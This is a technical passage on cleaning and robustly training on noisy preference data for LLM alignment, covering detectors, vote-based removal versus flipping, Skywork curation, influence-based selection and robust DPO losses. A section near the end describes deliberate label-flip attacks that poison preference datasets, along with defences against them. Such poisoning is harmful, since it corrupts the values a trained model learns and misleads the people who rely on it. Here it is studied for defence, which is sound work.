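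The simplest detector is an AI judge. GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and the method flags the pair if the rejected response scores higher. This costs about $350 for the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF, and any biases the judge has affect which pairs it flags.

Computing the reward gap requires no outside judge. Yeh and Li train eight models on the dataset, each with a different random seed, and average the gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. They then flag the 10–40% of pairs with the lowest average gap. RLTHF uses the same idea. However, if most labels favour long answers for no good reason, the models will learn that pattern, and the method will flag the pairs that don't follow it.

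One voting method flags a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A stricter version flags it only if all six do.

A developer can use prompt tags to select data without looking at the preference labels. A model tags each prompt with its topics and tasks, and the developer keeps 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or those that add new tags to the collection.

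The last detector uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model hesitates between at each step. The instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of a response is

$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ given } x}{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ alone}}$$

The score is the model's perplexity on the response given the prompt, divided by its perplexity on the response alone. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so if it is 6 with the prompt and 12 without, the score is 0.5. A score above 1 means that the prompt makes the response harder to predict, so the response may not be an answer to it. One version removes pairs if the chosen response's score is above 1 or very low. Another subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and flags the pairs with the lowest differences. Neither version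 directly checks whether an answer is true.

### What a vote buys, and when flipping works

Suppose three judges are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.84$$

Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose the judges always give the same verdict on 40% of pairs and judge the rest independently. The majority is then right 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 84% = 81% of the time. The correlation between the judges' errors is 0.4, about what Kohli measured among nine AI judges.

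With six independent judges of the same accuracy, the voting rule makes a large difference:

| Rule for flagging a pair | Flipped labels it catches | Correct labels it flags |
|---|---|---|
| One judge disagrees with the label | 75% | 25% |
| At least four of six disagree | 83% | 4% |
| All six disagree | 18% | 0.02% |

Flipping flagged labels lowers the error rate only when more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,600 pairs have wrong labels. At these rates, a single judge flags 300 of those 400, along with 300 of the 1,200 correct pairs. Removing all 600 flagged pairs leaves 1,000 pairs with 100 wrong labels, so the error rate falls from 25% to 10%. Flipping the 600 labels instead corrects 300 and spoils 300, so the error rate stays at 25%.

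Flipping every flagged pair replaces the dataset's labels with the judge's, so the result is only as accurate as the judge. Removing flagged pairs keeps only those where the judge's label matches the original. Under the four-of-six rule, the two methods give much closer results, with 5.5% of labels wrong after removal and 7.1% after flipping, and flipping keeps all the data. Flipping therefore makes sense only when the detector is very reliable and the problem with the pair is its label.

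### What happened when thirteen methods met four datasets

Yeh and Li cleaned HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of responses to harmful prompts. The datasets have between 8,677 and 160,800 training pairs each. For each version of a dataset, they trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on the chosen responses, then with one pass of DPO at a beta of 0.1. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores for most of the methods.

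| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
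| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Prompts with the most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs instead of removing them gave a lower reward on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping cut the reward to 3.18, half of what the policy got with no cleaning.

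The row for the unanimous vote makes that last figure hard to interpret. The pairs that all six models flag are a subset of those that a majority flags, so removing them should be a milder version of the best method and shouldn't do harm. But on PKU-SafeRLHF it lowered the reward to 3.27, about as much as flipping did. Perhaps a policy trained on this dataset either mostly refuses or mostly complies, and small changes to the data can switch it from one to the other. That would make 3.18 a poor measure of the damage from flipping.

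The training setup also penalises flipping twice. A wrong flip gives the policy a bad example to copy in SFT, before DPO even starts.

The gain on UltraFeedback is small, possibly because Yeh and Li started from Argilla's corrected version. On HH-RLHF, training on only the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, less than 4% of the data, worked better than training on everything.

Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote flagged. Many had unusable prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which flipping the label can't fix. They also suggest that a vote is better than a single judge at removing pairs in which both responses are harmful, because such pairs get mixed votes. But the rule needs at least four of six votes to flag a pair. If the models guessed independently, the rule would flag such a pair 34% of the time, while a single guessing judge would flag it up to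 half the time. The vote more likely does better because it makes fewer mistakes on other pairs.

The benchmark's second measure, the win-tie rate, is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scored the new policy's answer at least as high as that of the policy trained on uncleaned data. Because ties count as successes, a rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the new policy is better. Two equally good policies that tie on 30% of prompts would each get 65%. Majority-vote flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF got 55%, even though its average reward halved.

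Models also did nearly all the scoring. A policy trained on pairs selected by six reward models is likely to score well on a seventh, especially if the models learned from similar data. The results mostly held up under two other reward models, but one of them showed no gain on UltraFeedback. Nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many of the removed pairs were mislabeled.

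Within those limits, the main result is fairly robust. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training methods. With DPO on four other base models, it raised the average in 11 of 16 tests, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. Majority-vote removal is the best-supported choice here for a developer with an existing dataset and no budget for human labels. It took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs for the largest dataset.

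### Skywork-Reward-V2: people at the centre, models at the edges

The Skywork team had a much larger dataset to clean. They collected 40 million pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources to train reward models. Over 99% of the pairs contain text from language models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set gave almost no improvement.

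The pipeline has two stages. The first covers about a million pairs and starts with language models describing each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what a good response needs, and how to decide. People then label some pairs with the help of these notes, a search engine and AI assistants, but have to make the final decision themselves. Their labels are the gold set. Labels from AI judges are the silver set. The team repeated the following cycle eight times:

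1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. Look up unlabelled pairs that resemble the gold pairs it found difficult. If $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label, the system retrieves eight similar pairs when $p$ is 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, otherwise. A mistake therefore brings in eight new pairs, a correct answer with $p = 0.6$ brings in four, and one with $p = 0.9$ brings in one.
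3. Have several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. Each judge answers several times, and the system combines the answers.
4. Add the new AI labels to the silver set and any new human labels to the gold set.

The second stage handles the other 39 million or so pairs without people. It uses the best reward model from the first stage and a gold reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. If the best reward model agrees with a pair's label, the pair can stay as it is. If not, the AI judges decide, again with gold examples. A second filter keeps pairs whose original label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the judges. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained.

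The human labeling was small by comparison. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or around 100,000 in total. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, they cost $10,000 to $70,000.

Human curation also mattered most. In tests on the first cycle, it raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while curation by AI judges alone raised it by 0.1. Giving the judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. A separate test compared annotation procedures. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, those who also had the notes by 1.1, and those who followed the full procedure, including search and AI tools, by 3.2. The benefit of human curation therefore came largely from people who could check facts and run code.

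The 0.1 figure is probably out of date because the early judges included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human examples may still be worth their cost on matters of taste, where judges have improved least.

The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs was enough to beat that model on an earlier set of six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with the new reward model also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 after SFT alone to 40.9, whereas using the team's previous 8B reward model lowered it to 31.6.

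### Why flipping helped Skywork

The Skywork team also flipped discarded pairs, swapping the preferred and rejected responses, and put them back. In the first stage, this raised the reward model's score from 79.0 to 83.0 by the eighth cycle. Adding flipped pairs to the final training data raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. Yeh and Li, however, had found that flipping pairs did worse than removing them on nearly every dataset.

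Much of the difference seems to come from how often the detector is right. The Skywork team had people check samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or flip:

| Reward models making the decision | People agree with keeping | People agree with flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

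With the new pair of models, flipping 100 labels corrects 92 and spoils 8. With the earlier 8B model, it corrects 57 and spoils 43, so the new errors offset most of the corrections. Yeh and Li's committee included a later version of the same 27B model, and three of its six members build on the same Gemma model, so their votes are probably far from independent, and the six together may not be much more accurate than one model.

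Another Skywork test supports this explanation. With no human labels in the first stage, filtering alone reached 74.2 by the eighth cycle, and filtering plus flipping reached 74.5. Flipping slightly lowered the score in seven of the nine measurements along the way. With human guidance in the pipeline, the same treatment gained 2 to 5 points.

The two studies also trained different kinds of models. Skywork trained a reward model, which only has to rank responses, so it can learn from a pair whose chosen response is bad if the rejected one is worse. In Yeh and Li's setup, the policy first learns to imitate the chosen response, so a bad one does harm even if the rejected response is worse. Skywork's annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't judge, which would have removed many of the vague prompts that flipping can't fix.

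Nobody has trained the same policy on the same flipped pairs from both detectors, which would settle how much each difference matters. Until someone does, removing pairs is the safer default. A developer who wants to flip labels should first have people check a few hundred of the proposed flips, and remove the pairs instead if agreement is closer to 60% than to 90%. Some training losses tolerate a share of wrong labels, so cleaning doesn't have to catch everything.

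### Pairs that are wrong for one model

All of these methods treat quality as a property of the pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that it also depends on the model. They measure a pair's usefulness with an influence function, which estimates how training on one example changes the loss on a separate validation set. A small training step on pair $d$ moves the parameters against that pair's gradient, and this changes the validation loss by about

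$$-\eta\;\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell(d)$ the loss on the pair and $L_{\text{val}}$ the average loss on the validation set. The product of the two gradients is the pair's influence. With only two parameters and a validation gradient of (1, 1), a pair with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of 3, so training on it should help. A pair with gradient (−2, 1) has an influence of −1 and should hurt.

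Training on pairs with medium influence worked better than training on those with the highest influence. Zhang and colleagues split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each. Only the middle group steadily lowered the loss on test pairs. Low-influence pairs raised it, as expected, while high-influence pairs lowered it at first and then raised it, because a few margins grew very large while many others shrank. A likely reason is that the validation labels are themselves noisy, so the pairs that match them most closely also match their errors. The choice of validation set matters for the same reason. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which applies the method to reward models, describes designing validation sets for specific purposes. For instance, a set in which the shorter response is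 always better could help find the pairs that teach a preference for length.

Computing exact influence took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two measures that take five minutes. One is the pair's margin after a short first round of training, and the other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a second model trained on the validation set. Zhang and colleagues keep pairs in the middle range of both measures. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates against the SFT model after DPO on UltraFeedback.

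| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| 64%, at random | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64%, by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64%, by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64%, by the two measures | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| The pairs that the two measures discard | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The random selection shows that the gain doesn't come from using less data. But Zhang and colleagues tuned the cut-off points, which may make their method look better than it is. With Qwen, a method that generates new pairs from the SFT model scored higher, at 74.1, which fits the earlier evidence for on-policy data.

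Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, select pairs by difficulty instead. They train a model with DPO on a random half of the data and measure its loss on the other half. They do this for both halves of three random splits, which gives six models, and average the losses for each pair. A high loss means that models trained on other pairs tend to rank this pair's rejected response above the chosen one. Training only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 18.2 to 24.9 for Llama-3-8B and from 15.1 to 27.1 for Mistral-7B. The lower figures come from an earlier paper, so part of the gap may reflect different settings, but the harder half also lowered results in the team's own matched runs.

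Those pairs may be too hard, or they may be mislabeled. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset, saw no improvement, and concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. The test can't show that, because flipping helps only when more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping all of them would make 70% wrong. Label errors could therefore still be the main cause even if they affect only a large minority of these pairs.

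The better evidence comes from models of different sizes. With Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B. The number of wrong labels is the same for both, so the larger model does seem able to use some pairs that the smaller one can't. The larger model may also be better at ranking the wrong labels last, which would let it use more of the data before reaching them.

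If a pair's usefulness depends on the model, pairs selected for one model should work less well for another. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 7B model on pairs that a 3B model had ranked by difficulty. The ranking still helped, but slightly less than the 7B model's own ranking. At least within one model family, then, mostly the same pairs seem to be bad for both models, and a developer can save compute by ranking pairs with a small model.

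## Training when some labels remain wrong

No cleaning method finds every flipped label, so a policy nearly always trains on some. The harm depends on how many there are and whether they follow a pattern. Changing the loss can limit the damage, but the available losses work much better against random mistakes than against patterned ones.

### What flipped labels cost

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) flipped labels on purpose to measure the effect. The policy, T5-Large, had only 770 million parameters and wrote summaries and chat replies. The judgments of an 11-billion-parameter reward model were treated as the truth. When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it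 by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the policy when 45% of labels were wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were random. Neither a larger beta nor more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) reduced the harm.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar test on a newer model. They flipped a random share of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had already been through SFT, using DPO with a beta of 0.01 and LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against DPO models trained for two passes on the original labels. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model was the judge, and each figure averages three runs.

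| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| DPO, two passes | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

After two passes over the data, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered the score by about four points, the second 10% by about four more, and the third by another seven. The amount of training mattered about as much as the labels. Two passes with 20% of labels flipped scored higher than one pass with none flipped, which suggests that one pass was too little for this set-up.

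The original labels already contain errors. If 20% of them were wrong, flipping a random 20% would bring the total to 32% rather than 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors. The table therefore shows the harm from errors added to those already in the data.

A developer who tracks only held-out accuracy could miss this damage. With 30% of labels flipped, the two-pass model's accuracy on unflipped test pairs fell from 66.7% to 65.3%.

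### Why random flips partly average out

At the start of DPO, a flipped label produces a gradient of the same size as the correct label would, but in the opposite direction. If a random share $e$ of the labels is flipped, the average gradient is $(1-e) - e = 1-2e$ times what it would be with correct labels. With 20% flipped, it points the same way but is only 60% as large, and with 45% flipped, it is only 10% as large.

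Wrong labels weaken the training signal without reducing the random variation between pairs, so the policy needs more pairs to pick up the signal. The number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, 6.3 times at 30%, and 100 times at 45%, which would explain why the damage accelerated in the T5 experiment. In a test reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones, yet the scaling trend was the same as with noiseless labels. The paper's theory predicts, however, that noisy data needs more comparisons before the trend appears.

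Random flips also weaken the preferences that DPO learns, however much data there is. Suppose the better response should win 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 3. With 20% of labels flipped, it wins only 77% of the labelled comparisons, so DPO still ranks the two responses correctly but learns a margin of about 1.2.

Systematic label flips can reverse the preference order between responses. Suppose an AI judge is always right when the better response is the longer one, but wrong 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. If the better response is shorter in a third of the pairs, the overall flip rate is only 20%, but most labels within that third favour the worse response. Length is a shortcut feature here, so more data from the same judge won't correct the error.

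Luo and colleagues compared random label flips with flips tied to an irrelevant feature, using a simulation where the policy is a direction in a space of 10 or 50 features. With correct labels, the fitted direction was about 9 degrees off the true one. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, random flips raised DPO's error to 22 degrees, and flips tied to the irrelevant feature raised it to 34. The tied flips did more harm than random ones only when the features had a skewed distribution, as real features such as length usually do.

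In the T5 experiment, three types of noise did similar harm when applied at the same rate. But none of them depended on a surface feature, so the result doesn't rule out that systematic flips do more harm.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a developer can change the loss so that random flips cancel on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call the result robust DPO, or rDPO. Write $L(w,l)$ for the DPO loss when the label marks $w$ as chosen and $l$ as rejected, and $L(l,w)$ for the loss with the label swapped. The new loss $\hat L$, averaged over correct and flipped labels, should equal the DPO loss on the correct label. This has to hold whichever response is better:

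$$(1-e)\,\hat L(w,l) + e\,\hat L(l,w) = L(w,l)$$
$$(1-e)\,\hat L(l,w) + e\,\hat L(w,l) = L(l,w)$$

Multiply the first equation by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat L(l,w)$ cancel, and $\hat L(w,l)$ is left with the factor $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$. Dividing by it gives

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

Conservative DPO (cDPO), an older approach, uses label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. Its loss is $(1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$, with a plus sign where rDPO has a minus. The table compares the three losses at a flip rate of 0.2, for a pair where the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 1.

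| Loss | Label correct | Label flipped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.513 |
| cDPO | 0.513 | 1.113 | 0.633 |
| rDPO | −0.020 | 1.647 | 0.313 |

For rDPO, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is exactly the DPO loss on a correct label. cDPO moves the average further from that value because the labels already contain 20% flips and the loss mixes in another 20%. Over many similar pairs with a clearly better response, DPO settles at a margin of 1.4 and cDPO at 0.75.

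In the Qwen experiment with two passes, Luo and colleagues gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate. Compared with DPO, rDPO raised the win rate by 3.5 to 5.5 points, while cDPO lowered it by 2 to 5 points. With 30% of labels flipped, rDPO's win rate was 40.0%.

rDPO can't recover the information that flips destroy. Correct and flipped labels differ by 1.67 in the table instead of 1, so individual pairs add more noise to training. For a simplified policy with $d$ parameters, $n$ pairs and good coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error is at most of the order of

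$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

which agrees with the $1/(1-2e)^2$ growth in the number of pairs. The rDPO loss also never stops pushing. At a flip rate of 0.2, a pair's gradient weight stays above 0.33 however large its margin, while in DPO it falls towards zero. This could be a problem in long runs, where the policy may start to memorise individual pairs and the flips no longer cancel.

**A wrong estimate of the flip rate.** Suppose the true margin is 1 and 20% of labels are flipped. The margin that rDPO learns from many such pairs depends on the rate the developer assumes:

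| Assumed flip rate | 0 (plain DPO) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned margin | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.71 | no limit |

If rDPO's guess for the rate of flipped labels is too low, it corrects only part of the damage but still does better than plain DPO. Too high a guess makes the policy overconfident, and with a guess of 0.4 the margin grows for as long as training continues. When no labels were flipped in the simulation, assuming a positive rate gave rDPO a relative error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO.

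Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends values between 0.05 and 0.2. A developer could also have people check 400 random pairs. If 20% are wrong, the standard error is two percentage points, although disagreements among the people checking will make the estimate less reliable. A value near the low end is safer.

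### Judging each pair during training

rDPO applies the same correction to every pair. Other methods use the policy's own margins to estimate which labels are wrong. A strongly negative margin means that training has moved the policy towards the rejected response, usually because other pairs outweigh this one.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each pair as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied:

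1. Train with ordinary DPO for a warm-up period, until the margins carry some information.
2. Subtract the running average of the margins from each pair's margin and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result $z$.
3. Turn $z$ into three weights that add up to one. A high $z$ favours "correct", a low $z$ favours "flipped", and a $z$ near zero favours "tied".
4. Use these weights to combine the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label swapped, and a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction.
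5. Blend the result with the ordinary DPO loss, relying on it more when one of the three weights dominates.

With equal starting weights and the method's two temperature settings at 1, a pair with $z=-2$ counts as 96% flipped. At $z=0$ each weight is one third, and the method trains on the pair as ordinary DPO would.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best robust method won 55.5%. The judge was again a Skywork reward model, which may exaggerate the gain. With that judge, PLC-DPO's win rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it was 56.8% on a sample of AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% on Vicuna.

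RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If $m$ is the pair's margin, the method models the probability of its label as $w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 means that the label carries no information, and 0 reverses it. In the Qwen runs, training worked as follows:

1. Use ordinary DPO for the first 7% of the updates.
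2. Divide each margin by the typical spread of recent margins to get $z$, and compute the agreement $a = \tanh(z/2)$, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. If $a$ is zero or positive, set $w=1$.
4. If $a$ is negative, set

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda\,(1-a)}{2\,|a|\,(1+\lambda)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for doubting a label.

5. Reduce the penalty for pairs whose weight has fallen, and repeat the calculation until the weights settle.
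6. Update the policy with the weighted pairs.

The penalty started at 1.34, so any pair with $z$ above −0.85 kept its full weight. At $z=-2$, the agreement is −0.76, and the weight starts at 0.66 and settles at 0.64. With these settings, the weight can't fall below 0.54, however low the policy's agreement with the label. RW-DPO therefore never reversed a label in these runs and only reduced the influence of doubtful ones, in the most extreme cases to almost nothing.

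The table gives win rates against the same two-pass DPO models as before.

| Method | Passes | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | one | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| RW-DPO | one | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
| PLC-DPO | two | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | two | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two passes through the data, flipping more labels no longer lowers the win rate, and both methods beat DPO trained on unflipped labels. After one pass, both stay ahead of DPO, but their win rates still fall by 16 or 17 points as the share of flipped labels rises from zero to 30%. Developers who make only one pass are therefore unlikely to get the flat results in the last two rows.

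RW-DPO missed most of the flipped labels, so these methods may not work mainly by finding them. It lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others. With 10% of labels flipped, three quarters of the pairs it down-weighted had not been flipped. The team calculated that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own test, where a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time.

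Both methods also outperform DPO on data with no deliberately flipped labels. Errors in the original labels may explain some of this gain, but I suspect much of it comes from no longer forcing the policy to fit pairs that contradict what it has learned elsewhere, whether or not their labels are wrong. That would fit the earlier finding that training on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback worked better than training on all of it.

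As the flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, the two-pass RW-DPO model's win rate rose, but its accuracy on unflipped test pairs fell from 65.1% to 61.2%, a larger drop than DPO's.

### How much one label can reveal

Even a perfect method would miss some flips. Luo and colleagues consider a detector that knows the true margin $m$ of a pair, and assume that the label is as likely to be flipped as not. The best it can do is to call a label flipped whenever it contradicts the margin. But under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest label sometimes contradicts the margin too, so the detector is wrong with probability

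$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|m|}}$$

The error is 50% for a tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. The detector would need a margin of about 10 on every pair to classify all the labels in a dataset of 20,000 pairs correctly, since the required margin grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

Flips are usually less common than correct labels, which makes reversing a label riskier. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the true margin is 1. The probability that a label contradicts the margin because it was flipped is 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.146, and the probability that it does so without being flipped is 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.215. Only 40% of contradicting labels are therefore flips, and reversing them all would add more errors than it removed. At a margin of 3, 83% are flips, and reversing them all would remove more errors than it added. The break-even point is a margin of about 1.4.

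When the simulation flipped only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and under 1% of the other pairs. It detected flips much less well on Qwen, which suggests that a language model's margins poorly reflect the true ones.

The limit applies when each pair has only one label, so adding a second, independent label to doubtful pairs avoids it. A second label isn't worth collecting for the very closest pairs, because a policy loses little by ranking two nearly equal responses in the wrong order.

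### When somebody flips labels on purpose

Labellers, or anyone who can edit a public dataset, could flip labels deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tests several defences on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which comes from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. That rate is meant as a severe test, not an estimate of what happens in practice. The policy was a simple linear model on top of fixed text representations, so the results may not carry over to a full language model.

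The table gives the KL divergence between a policy trained on unflipped labels with plain DPO and each of the others. Lower is better.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips on high-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
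| Penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

rDPO is the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Its guarantee assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, independently of the rest. A deliberate attack concentrates the flips where they do most damage, and in those places more than half of the labels can be wrong.

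For example, the biased judge from earlier labels only 40% of pairs correctly when the better response is shorter. DPO learns to give the better response in these pairs a 40% chance of winning. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, rDPO lowers this to (0.4 − 0.2)/0.6, or 33%, so the correction magnifies the error.

Dr. DPO reduces the weight of pairs with a high loss. This helps if those pairs have flipped labels, but once the policy has started to fit the flipped labels, the correctly labeled pairs have the high loss. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO could fail in the same way because they also rely on what the policy has learned so far. The comparison didn't include them, but Luo and colleagues note that flips tied to a feature can spoil the initial DPO fit that their guarantees depend on.

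Trimming removes the pairs where a flip would change the gradient most. In the linear model, the size of that change depends only on how much the two responses differ, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are wrong. Trimming removed all the flipped pairs when the attack targeted high-impact pairs, but only 42% of them when it was aimed at a target policy. Trimming also needs an upper limit on the number of flips. Setting that limit at 30% when nothing was flipped gave a divergence of 0.018 because good data was lost.

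The methods that held up against targeted flips restrain the policy. The penalty discourages its parameters from moving away from the reference model's, and WDPO, which was designed for distribution shift, has a similar effect in this linear setting. With no flips, however, this restraint leaves WDPO 0.096 from the clean policy, further than DPO is after 30% random flips. Across three datasets, trimming with a penalty beat DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips it could do more harm than the flips themselves.

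For most developers, relabelling is probably a better defence than any of these losses. If the developer discards the labels from an untrusted source and has an AI judge compare the responses again, flipped labels have no effect. At the April 2026 prices given earlier, having the judge read 160,000 pairs in both orders would cost between about $32 and $1,280, depending on the judge, plus the cost of its output. The new labels would contain the judge's systematic errors, but nobody would have chosen those errors to do harm.

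## Choosing the size and mix of the data, and the optimiser

Once developers have made the labels about as reliable as they can, they still have to choose how many pairs to use, which tasks to cover, and which algorithm to train with. When Lambert and colleagues varied the number of pairs for Tülu 3 in 2024, scores rose if they added pairs with new prompts, but not if they paired the same responses in more ways. Later, Skywork gained almost nothing from millions of uncurated pairs, and several teams have since trained better models by discarding most of their pairs.

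### Training on a tenth of the pairs

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why fewer pairs can be better. Noise in the labels makes the fitted preferences too weak. A pair with a large reward gap is less likely to have a flipped label, and any noise in it probably favours the label. Training on such pairs therefore exaggerates preferences, which offsets the weakening but can overshoot, so the method needs early stopping or a penalty on large changes.

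Their selection method works as follows:

1. Train a small model with DPO on a random sample of the pairs, then compute its margin on every pair in the dataset. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave similar margins, so a cheap model is enough.
2. Have a separate reward model score both responses, and take the gap.
3. Turn each of these two numbers into a probability that the label is right, rising in a straight line from 0 at a lower limit to 1 at an upper limit.
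4. Combine the two probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and keep the pairs with the highest result:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If the two sources give 0.9 and 0.6, the result is 0.93, but if they give 0.9 and 0.2, it falls to 0.69. The second source adds a lot of information, because margins and reward gaps correlated only weakly on UltraFeedback, and some pairs with large positive margins had strongly negative reward gaps.

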